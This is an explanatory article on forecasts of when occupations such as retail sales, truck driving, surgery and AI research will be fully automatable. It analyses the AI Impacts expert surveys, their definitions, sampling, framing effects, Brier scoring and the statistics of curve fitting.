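# Expert and crowd forecasts of when occupations will be fully automatable

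## What a forecast of full automation claims

A forecast of full automation is an estimate of when machines will be able to do all of a human job, or every human job. Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of AI researchers for such estimates, forecasting websites have put the question to the public, and standing panels of specialists and experienced forecasters have given their own dates. A typical answer attaches a probability to a year, such as a 50% chance by 2047. The answers differ by decades, sometimes within a single survey, and much of the difference comes from how people interpreted the question. Reading these forecasts correctly requires a few terms from labor economics and forecasting.

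### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. O*NET, a US government database, breaks down some 800 occupations this way. For retail salespersons, O*NET OnLine lists 24 tasks. Several involve talking to customers, such as greeting them, finding out what they want and explaining how to use a product. Several are clerical, such as computing prices, taking payment and balancing the cash drawer. Others are physical work on the shop floor, such as arranging displays, cleaning shelves, wrapping gifts and helping a customer try on a jacket. The list also includes watching for thieves.

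The question "can AI do this job?" can have a different answer for each task on the list. A chatbot can explain the returns policy but cannot wipe a counter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lays out the standard economic model, in which a firm compares the cost of having a worker or a machine do each task and chooses the cheaper one. As machines improve or fall in price, firms give them more tasks. The median US retail salesperson earned $17.03 an hour in 2025, so a shelf-cleaning robot has to do an hour's worth of cleaning for less than roughly that wage plus the shop's other costs of employing someone.

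Tasks also differ in how closely they depend on each other. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) argues that AI can take over a single task from a loosely connected set and leave a narrower human job, while strongly complementary tasks tend to stay together. In retail sales, stocktaking is probably easy to separate, since a machine could do it overnight. Advising a customer, fetching another size and checking the fit are harder to separate, because each step uses what the salesperson learned in the one before.

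### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who predicts that "AI will automate retail sales" might mean that a machine can do some of the job's tasks, that a machine can do all of them, that shops will use such machines, or that fewer people will work as salespeople.

The claim about some tasks is the weakest, and most exposure measures (scores for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change) are built on it. The AI company Anthropic used one such set of ratings in a March 2026 study. The raters had asked whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast, which still leaves a person doing the task. On their scale, a model could do this for 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations.

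"Fully automatable" belongs to the claim about the whole job. The wording that most of the later literature leans on comes from the AI Impacts survey, a questionnaire for AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call an occupation fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." Each part of that sentence raises the bar:

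- "Unaided" rules out a machine that needs a person standing by. A self-checkout till fails here, since the customer does the scanning and an attendant clears the errors.
- "Better and more cheaply" rules out a robot that sells shoes superbly at $200 an hour, and also a cheap one that annoys everybody.

The survey also makes its definition easier to meet by excluding any part of a job for which being human is itself the advantage, with jury service as the example. Retail sales can therefore count as fully automatable even if some shoppers prefer dealing with a person. The instructions include the line "Think feasibility, not adoption," which means respondents should judge whether a machine could do the work rather than whether employers actually use it.

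Two terms from the same survey extend the idea to the whole economy. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when every occupation is fully automatable.

Adoption can trail far behind feasibility. In the computer and mathematical occupations where the ratings gave 94%, Anthropic found that actual use of Claude covered 33% of tasks. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and people also use other companies' models, so the true gap is probably smaller. Anthropic's reasons for a lag are legal limits, the need for particular software, and the need for a human to check the result. For example, the raters judged that a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, and Anthropic agreed but had never seen Claude do it. Use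 varies even among people with the same job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI. Exposure scores explained only some of the variation in who used it.

Whether employment falls is a separate question. Automating tasks displaces labor, but it also lowers costs, and a firm that sells more as a result may need more people for the tasks that remain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Some 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used Danish payroll records to study firms that first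 used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at non-adopters had. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but showed no sign of extra layoffs. Total Danish employment barely changed because these firms were too small to affect it much.

The four claims need not come true in a fixed order. Employment can fall well before an occupation is fully automatable, as when the Danish firms cut back on hiring with tools that could not do whole jobs unaided. A shop might also install a machine because it is cheap, even if it does worse work than the staff. Conversely, official projections show little or no change between 2025 and 2035 in the number of US retail salespersons, now about four million. A forecaster could accept that projection and still expect the occupation to become fully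 automatable before 2035, because the forecast concerns what machines will be able to do, not how many people will be employed.

### From a single year to a curve

Forecasters rarely believe they know the year in which an occupation will become fully automatable, so they can instead give the probability that it will have happened by each year. For example, a forecaster might give retail sales a 5% chance of being fully automatable by one date, 20% by a later date, and 60% by a date later still. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a cumulative probability curve. The curve can never go down, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. It is steepest in the years when the forecaster thinks the event is most likely to happen, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

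The even-odds date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The forecaster thinks full automation is as likely to arrive before that date as to arrive later or not at all. News reports tend to quote this date alone, often as though the forecaster had predicted full automation in that year.

Most surveys cannot collect a whole curve from each respondent, so they collect a few points on it. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves to produce a single aggregate forecast for the group.

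The dates forecasters give for other probabilities add information that the even-odds date leaves out. In the survey's 2016 round, the median answers put the even-odds date ten years away for both writing good Python code and reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. The 10% and 90% dates were three and twenty years away for the code, and five and fifteen for the reading. Respondents were much less sure about the code, and they saw a real chance of getting it very soon.

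For whole occupations, the dates a forecast gives for different probabilities can be decades apart. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A government that wants to prepare for a one-in-ten chance of every job becoming fully automatable would find the 2037 date much more useful than the 2116 date. The 90% date is also useful because it shows how long a delay the forecaster would find unsurprising.

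### Scoring a forecast

A probability is awkward to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it fails to happen, that is no disgrace, because three in ten such events should fail. The usual remedy is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a way to grade rain forecasts. In the version now in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and that number, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose two people forecast an event, and it happens:

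- Forecast of 90%: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Forecast of 60%: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

If the event had not happened, the bolder forecaster would have scored 0.81 and the more cautious one 0.36. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

The score also has a property that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was after from the start: it gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. Say that somebody truly believes an event has probability *p* and announces *f*. The score they should expect is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², and a little algebra shows that this is smallest when *f* equals *p*. With a belief of 70%, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to certainty gives 0.30. Brier's view was that a forecaster who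 put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and old scores need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

To score a forecast curve, one picks a date and compares the probability the curve gives for that date with what happened. The 2016 survey asked when a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, which was about the closest its short-term questions came to retail sales work. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and a half, and 90% within ten. Levermore (2023) checked the forecast at five and a half years, where the curve stood at 50%, and judged that no machine had met the standard. The forecast therefore contributes a squared error of (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25,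 the same as an uninformed guess of 50%.

One result like that is almost no evidence of the forecasters' skill, because telling good judgment from luck takes many resolved questions. FAOL is a single event that may be a century away, so any check on the long-range forecasts has to rely on nearer questions of this kind. Levermore points out that people who forecast near events well may not do as well on distant ones.

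### Why feasibility is hard to score

These forecasts assume that someone can tell whether the event happened. Adoption can mostly be checked by counting. Feasibility is harder to check because it concerns what would happen if somebody tried. For the individual tasks in the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if a top lab with ample money and staff could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. They tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would decide to.

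Forecasting websites try to keep out questions of this type. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to apply a "Clairvoyance Test", which a question passes if someone with a perfect view of the future could say definitely whether the event occurred. A clairvoyant could report how many shops employ salespeople in 2040 and what every robot on the market costs, but those facts would not settle whether a lab that never tried to build a robot salesperson could have built one.

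As a result, a public demonstration can show that a task is feasible, but no observation can quite show that it is not. As Levermore notes, a task can be feasible without having been done. Levermore counted a task as feasible only if a lab had done it and disclosed it. The survey was then six and a half years old, but the definition allows an extra year, so Levermore checked the forecasts for five and a half years. This rule is sensible, but it makes the forecasters look more overoptimistic than they were, because it counts as failures the tasks that labs could have done but didn't attempt, or did in private.

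Some of those failures may reflect a lack of interest in the task rather than its difficulty. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 90% chance that within six years a machine would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a mobile game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Levermore marked this as not achieved. There is a regular competition for programs that play the game, but it has drawn little interest, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

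Full automation is harder to verify for occupations than for tasks, because even an apparent "yes" can be wrong. If shoe shops no longer employed any salespeople, machines might have learned to do the job better and more cheaply. It is just as possible that customers had started buying shoes online and measuring their own feet, in which case the occupation would have disappeared without machines having learned to do it. The cost condition is also hard to check, since nobody knows what a robot would cost at scale until somebody makes it at scale.

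Metaculus recommends replacing a question that fails the test with several specific ones that pass. For retail sales, one might ask whether a chain will run 100 clothing shops with no staff on the floor by a given date, or whether a machine will match experienced salespeople in a published trial at a lower hourly cost. Forecasts on either question can be properly scored. But both outcomes also depend on whether some company thinks the attempt is worth the money, which the survey's respondents were told to leave out.

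## What AI researchers said about four occupations

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the AI Impacts survey with changing co-authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the team asked when the same four jobs would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, the respondents' own occupation.

### The three waves

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave of the survey, which went to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the researchers offered a financial reward for completing it, though the paper does not give the amount.

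In 2022 AI Impacts again surveyed authors from the same two conferences (NIPS had become NeurIPS), but contacted only a random half of them because another team was surveying the other half. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, some partial, from about 4,271 people contacted. Anyone who had taken part in 2016 got the same questions again, so that AI Impacts could also see whether individuals had changed their minds.

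The 2023 wave drew on six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,003 randomly chosen researchers were invited with the offer of a $50 reward and another 1,003 without one. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the reward to everyone, including those first invited without it. AI Impacts put the median completion time at 16 minutes, making the reward equivalent to nearly $190 an hour.

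| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | Authors at two conferences | Random half of authors at the same two | Authors at six venues |
| Contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Payment | Amount not stated | Not reported | $50 |
| Answered the question on all occupations | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The journal paper includes no survey wave after October 2023, so its forecasts reflect opinions from the year after ChatGPT's release, not from 2025.

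### Which questions each person got

The bottom row of the table matters most for the four occupations. The full questionnaire took more than 15 minutes, so the survey software gave each person a random selection of questions. Most people got the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, while a smaller group got the questions about occupations instead. Judging by how many people answered the last question in that set, the dates for truck drivers and surgeons come from a little over a quarter of the respondents in each wave, which was only about 100 people in 2016.

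The software also randomly assigned each respondent to one framing, fixed-years or fixed-probabilities, for every question about dates. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (Expert Survey on Progress in AI) shows the questions given to the fixed-probabilities group. Respondents read a definition of "fully automatable" and then, for each of the four occupations, filled in the number of years until there would be a small chance (10%), a roughly even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of reaching it. The question was about "present-day occupations", so someone who expects surgeons in 2060 to mainly supervise robots should still have answered for the surgeon's job as it is now. Respondents then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become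 fully automatable, and finally gave a date for full automation of labor (FAOL). The questionnaire in AI Impacts (2022) repeats the definition word for word.

Grace and colleagues corrected answers from a few people who entered a year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, such as "10". They discarded answers that gave lower probabilities for later years. In the 2023 wave, they counted "never" as 100 million years. In all, they dropped at most 1,356 of that wave's 17,793 answers about dates, or just under 8%.

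### How typical the respondents were

Between 15% and 21% of the people contacted responded, and they might be the ones with strong feelings about AI. These response rates are not unusual, but an ordinary response rate can still produce a lopsided sample. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for a survey sent to over 20,000 people was about 10%.

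The teams tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's content, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. This worked only partly in 2023, because the emails linked to the earlier surveys, which some recipients would have known anyway. Still, only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

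Both teams also looked up public information on random samples of people who had and had not responded. In 2016 Grace and colleagues described the differences as small, which slightly understates them. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations, compared with 4,528 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1. About 5% of respondents were women, compared with 10% of non-respondents.

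The 2023 check covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found a similar imbalance. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

So the sample leans toward academics and less-cited researchers. This would distort the dates only if the missing people had different expectations, and Grace and colleagues found no significant link between most of these traits and views on HLMI. The exception was that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Having too few of them probably makes the combined forecast too late, perhaps by a year or less. Checks like this can't detect differences in traits that nobody measured, such as temperament.

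People can also skip individual questions, but on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90% answered, asked the fixed-probabilities group when the job of AI researcher would be fully automatable.

### The dates

The 2016 paper gives even-odds dates for three of the occupations: 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespersons and 2053 for surgeons. For the fourth, AI researcher, it gives dates only by region.

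For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues show the occupations as dots on a chart, without printed years. The 2023 dates in the table are therefore approximate. They are inferred from the 2023 chart, which lists everything in order of date, and from the dates the text gives for several of its tasks. Truck drivers fall between two tasks that respondents put 12 years away, or about 2035, and retail salespersons come just before them. Surgeons come after the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents put at 2050, and their date is later than the one respondents gave in 2016. AI researchers come between surgeons and FAOL.

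| Occupation | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change from 2022 to 2023 (fixed-probabilities group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2023 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years earlier |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About the same as in 2023 | About 2035 | No clear change |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than in 2023 | After 2053 | 5.9 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | Later than in 2023 | After surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 years earlier |

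In 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to do truck driving four years before retail sales, but by 2023 they expected retail sales slightly sooner. The order may well have changed between the 2022 and 2023 waves, since the retail date moved and the truck date hardly did. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), a chart based on the 2022 wave, still puts truck drivers ahead, with a 90% chance of being fully automatable within 50 years, compared with 80% for retail salespersons. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, and much of a salesperson's work is conversation, so chatbots seem the most likely cause.

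In 2016, AI researchers expected truck driving to be fully automatable in 11 years. In 2023, researchers expected it to take about 12 more years. But the expected wait for retail sales fell over the same period, from 15 years to between 8 and 12.

### What moved, and how surely

Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecasts for all four occupations were earlier in 2023 than in 2022. They tested whether such changes were larger than chance would produce, using the answers of the fixed-probabilities group. They used averages that leave out the most extreme answers, because a single "never", entered as 100 million years, would dominate an ordinary average.

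The shifts for retail and AI researchers are fairly secure, since differences that large would appear less than 1% of the time if opinion had not changed. The surgeon result is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.6 years, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. The team ran 39 of these tests, so about two should have produced results that strong by chance. The estimated shift for truck drivers was a tenth of a year in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval extending more than two years on either side.

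The shifts may also be a little smaller than they look. The paper describes the tested quantity as the predicted time until an event, and respondents gave that time in years from the day they answered. The two waves were fourteen months apart. If the test compared waits rather than calendar dates, about a year of each shift only reflects the time between waves. That would leave shifts of roughly five years for surgeons and two and a half for retail salespersons.

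The evidence suggests that forecasts didn't change only because the 2023 survey added four venues. Forecasts from 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences differed from those of the other respondents by less than half a year for each of the four occupations.

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and earlier dates only for AI researcher. The 2016 respondents answered at a time when Grace and colleagues could write that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade, and later respondents had seen more of that decade. The 2016 dates also come from so few people that part of the difference could be noise.

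The claim that AI researchers' timelines are shrinking is therefore true of all four occupations over the fourteen months before October 2023, but of only one over the seven years before that date.

### The last job to go

Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents wrote in an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into O\*NET's job families. These were the most common:

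- Computer and mathematical: 91 answers
- Life, physical and social science: 77
- Healthcare practitioners and technical: 56
- Management: 49
- Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media: 39

These respondents mostly named work done at a desk or in a laboratory, and no manual trade made the top five. Someone who thinks robots are the bottleneck might have expected plumbers or electricians near the top.

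AI researchers most often named computer and mathematical work as a field that would be automated late, which conflicts with its 94% exposure rating. Both could be right, since the last few percent may include the hardest part, such as deciding what is worth building or proving. Job families are also broad. O\*NET groups mathematicians with help-desk workers, but a respondent who wrote "mathematician" was not making a prediction about help-desk work.

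A less flattering explanation is that people find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own work. Most of the respondents are computer scientists, and they had just answered a question about AI researchers, which would have brought that kind of job to mind. In 2023 they also expected AI researcher to be the last of the four listed occupations to become fully automatable. But they may have good reasons, since insiders see parts of a job that outsiders miss. There is also an argument that AI research will be automated late, because machines that could do it might soon learn to do everything else. The write-in counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

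In the fixed-probabilities group, the date respondents gave for the occupation they expected to become fully automatable last was also about 32 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 5 to 59 years. That is a big shift, but respondents were guessing about events that many of them placed far in the future, and they did not all name the same job.

### Who expects automation sooner

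Forecasts differed most clearly by where respondents took their first degree. In 2016 the combined forecast put HLMI 30 years away among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. In a regression that controlled for gender, seniority, citations and question framing, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with a North American degree expected a wait nearly three times as long as those with an Asian one. The difference between the two regions was significant again in 2022 and 2023. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Where someone studied is also a rough proxy for their background, because many people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere.

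The 2016 paper breaks down the four occupations by region too, in years from 2016 to even odds:

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |

Asian-educated respondents gave an earlier date than North Americans for every job, but the gap ranged from under five months for truck drivers to ten years for retail sales. Europeans gave the latest dates for trucks and surgery and the earliest for AI research. About 100 people answered, so each region probably had 30 or fewer respondents, and the smaller differences may mean nothing.

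Neither citation count nor years in the field predicted when a person expected HLMI, in 2016 or in 2023. This helps answer the most obvious complaint about the sample, that it under-represents senior, highly cited researchers. But in 2023 Grace and colleagues split just over 200 people into four groups of 36 to 65. Groups that small would reveal a large gap between junior and senior researchers but could easily miss one of a few years.

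These comparisons also used the HLMI question, which went to different people from the occupation questions. It is reasonable to guess that seniority matters just as little for the surgeon date, but nobody has shown this. The same caution applies to comparisons with fields outside machine learning. The 2016 team was reassured by a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which roboticists gave a median HLMI date of 2065, close to the 2057 given by the team's own respondents. Roboticists might still disagree with machine learning researchers about trucks or surgery, which require a machine with a body.

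### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues warn that their participants were "AI experts, not forecasting experts". They cite research in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. They also note that respondents disagreed so much on many questions that most of them must be wrong. Respondents seem partly aware of this. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 56% said a moderate amount or a lot.

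AI researchers may still be worth listening to because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace and colleagues add that progress in many fields of research has been quite regular over long periods, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than the forecast of one person picked at random. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't correct errors that the whole field shares, such as misjudging how quickly robots will improve.

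The respondents also lack some knowledge relevant to the four occupations. A machine learning researcher has no particular reason to know what a robot surgeon would cost to build, insure and maintain, or what a truck driver's job involves besides driving.

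## How the question and the statistics move the date

The 2016 survey's date for retail salespersons, 2031, is the year when the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. Asking the question in a different form changes that year a great deal, and using a different kind of average can too, but fitting a different kind of curve hardly changes it.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

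The fixed-probabilities group gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable, and the fixed-years group gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a definite probability curve in mind would answer either question with points from that curve, so the answers of two randomly assigned groups should lie on roughly the same curve.

They don't. These are the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

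| Occupation | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

On retail sales, the groups nearly agree about the first decade. The fixed-years group gave a 30% chance at ten years, and a straight line between the fixed-probabilities group's 10% and 50% answers gives about 34%. At 20 years, the fixed-years group gave a 60% chance, while the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90%.

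The gap is wider for jobs whose automation seems further off. Both groups gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable within ten years, but one group gave AI research a 50% chance within 50 years and the other gave it 10%.

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions still produced different forecasts in 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw answers from that year's survey. The fixed-years group gave a median 50% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% by then or sooner. The published date, somewhere between 2031 and 2035, combines the two groups' answers. It would have been roughly a decade later if AI Impacts had used only the fixed-years form.

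The survey's best-known number, the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), has the same problem. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-years group gave even odds of HLMI within 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group gave even odds within 17. The 2047 date, 24 years away, combines the two groups' answers and matches neither. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

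The form of the question can affect the apparent direction of a trend. In the combined forecasts, the expected wait for full automation of retail sales got shorter between 2016 and 2023. But in the fixed-years group, the median chance of it happening within 20 years fell from 60% to 50%. The 2016 figure comes from only about 50 people, so this drop could easily be noise.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also found the effect for HLMI in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts saw it when testing questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. But AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest" in *Chance date bias*. In the 2016 regression of HLMI dates, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities form shortened the expected wait by about 29%, which only just reached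 statistical significance. They also note that recent surveys of HLMI before theirs had used the fixed-probabilities form, which would make those surveys' dates look early compared with a blend of the two forms.

### What might cause the gap

Nobody has established the cause, but the 32 short-term tasks in the 2016 wave offer some clues, because many of the two groups' medians refer to the same date. For 15 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance. The effect on these tasks was weak, with the fixed-years group's median chance at ten years below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

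The effect is strong near the top of the curve. For 14 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's 90% date was exactly 10 or 20 years away. The fixed-years group gave less than 90% for that date on 13 of them, often much less. On folding laundry, for example, the fixed-years group gave a 55% chance by the year the other group gave for 90%. So either people asked for years bunch their three answers too closely, or people asked for chances spread theirs too widely.

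Many respondents seem to have chosen convenient round numbers. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities medians were either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. These 13 tasks range from transcribing speech in a noisy room to beating the fastest human runners over five kilometers.

The fixed-years form may also influence the answers. People who see a list of 10, 20 and 50 years may take 50 years as a reasonable time to wait and spread their probabilities across that range. One could test this by offering different groups different dates. The HLMI question does say 40 years where the others say 50, but this was an accident, and everyone in the fixed-years group saw the same mistake, so there is nothing to compare it with.

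Some people also misread the fixed-years form, apparently thinking they had to divide 100% among the three dates, when each answer should have included the chance for the earlier dates. In 2023 Grace and colleagues dropped 117 answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who consistently gave numbers like 10, 30 and 60 would have stayed in the data and appeared to expect automation later than they did. This misreading can't explain much of the gap for retail sales, because the 2016 medians add up to over 180%.

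Another possibility is that the fixed-probabilities form, by asking when the chance will reach 90%, presumes that it will. Respondents could type "never", and a few did, but it is easier to express doubt by typing a low percentage, as the fixed-years form allows. This might matter for AI research, but it matters less for retail sales, where the 2023 fixed-years group gave a median chance of 90% by 2073 and over a quarter of them gave 100%.

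The fixed-years group was willing to give AI research a 0% or 1% chance, so a general reluctance to type extreme percentages does not fit the pattern.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, report a result that seems at first to contradict the rest. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system with subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain, would exist, and they also assigned the two framings at random. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference in median forecasts between the framings (p = 0.88).

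But the raw answers show a familiar pattern, with AI researchers in the fixed-probabilities group putting a 90% chance at 2100 and those in the fixed-years group giving 70% for that year. The test covered the middle of the curve, where the effect was also weak for the 2016 tasks. Dreksler and colleagues add that their fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never", which may have made its dates too early.

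Some evidence favors the fixed-years form, and so the later dates, but it doesn't settle which form to believe. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment in which people either found the value that matched a fixed probability or judged the probability of fixed values. Judging fixed values was slightly but consistently better. The results were more accurate and more precise, fewer of them were out of order, and most participants preferred the method. However, a slight edge in a laboratory task is weak evidence for moving a forecast of HLMI by 17 years. Zhang and colleagues call for research on the cause of the effect and the accuracy of each form.

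### Fitting a curve to three numbers

The researchers need a curve for each person because the two groups answered different questions. An answer of "13 years until 50%" can't be averaged directly with one of "60% within 20 years", but a full curve gives each person's probability for any year. Curves also let the researchers compare waves, since "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first wave and 2043 in the third.

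Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years as

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/θ) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Here *k* controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches or squeezes it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer searched for the *k* and θ that made the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

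(*p*₁ − F(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − F(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − F(*t*₃))²

where *p*₁ is the probability that the respondent paired with *t*₁ years, and so on.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but generally not three. If one person had given the 2016 retail medians as their answers (10% at 5 years, 50% at 13.5 and 90% at 20), the gamma curve through the first two points would reach only about 73% at 20 years. The least-squares curve would spread the error across all three points, giving about 2% at 5 years, 53% at 13.5 and 86% at 20.

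The compromise curve fits the low answer badly. The hypothetical respondent gave automation within five years a 10% chance, but the curve puts it at about 2%. This happens because least squares gives an error of eight percentage points the same weight wherever it occurs, even though going from 10% to 2% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 58%.

Adamczewski found much worse cases in the real data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, making the odds 777 times as high. Fits were extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses examined.

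Adamczewski's preferred way to judge a gamma fit is log loss. It adds up the following over the three points:

−[*p* ln F(*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − F(*t*))]

Log loss grows quickly when the curve is close to 0% or 100% and the respondent's answer is not. For the imaginary person, it is lowest for a curve with about 8%, 59% and 85% at the three dates. This curve fits the 10% answer better and the middle answer somewhat worse.

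A more flexible curve avoids the trade-off. Adamczewski developed a family of smooth curves that pass exactly through all three of the respondent's answers, though no curve can show what the respondent believed between those points. The method is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

Changing the fitting method barely moves the combined forecast, whether the change is to log loss, flexible curves or another standard family such as the Weibull distribution. Most gamma fits were acceptable. In the worst ones, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one, so the fits stayed fairly close to people's even-odds dates. The imaginary person's even-odds date is 13.5 years away as entered, about 13 under least squares and about 12 under log loss. Adamczewski still doesn't fully understand why the effect on the combined forecast is so small.

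### Averaging the curves

To combine *n* people's curves, Grace and colleagues take the mean of their probabilities for each year:

F̄(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year in which F̄(*t*) reaches 50%. F̄(*t*) is also the chance that a date drawn at random from a randomly chosen respondent's curve is no more than *t* years away.

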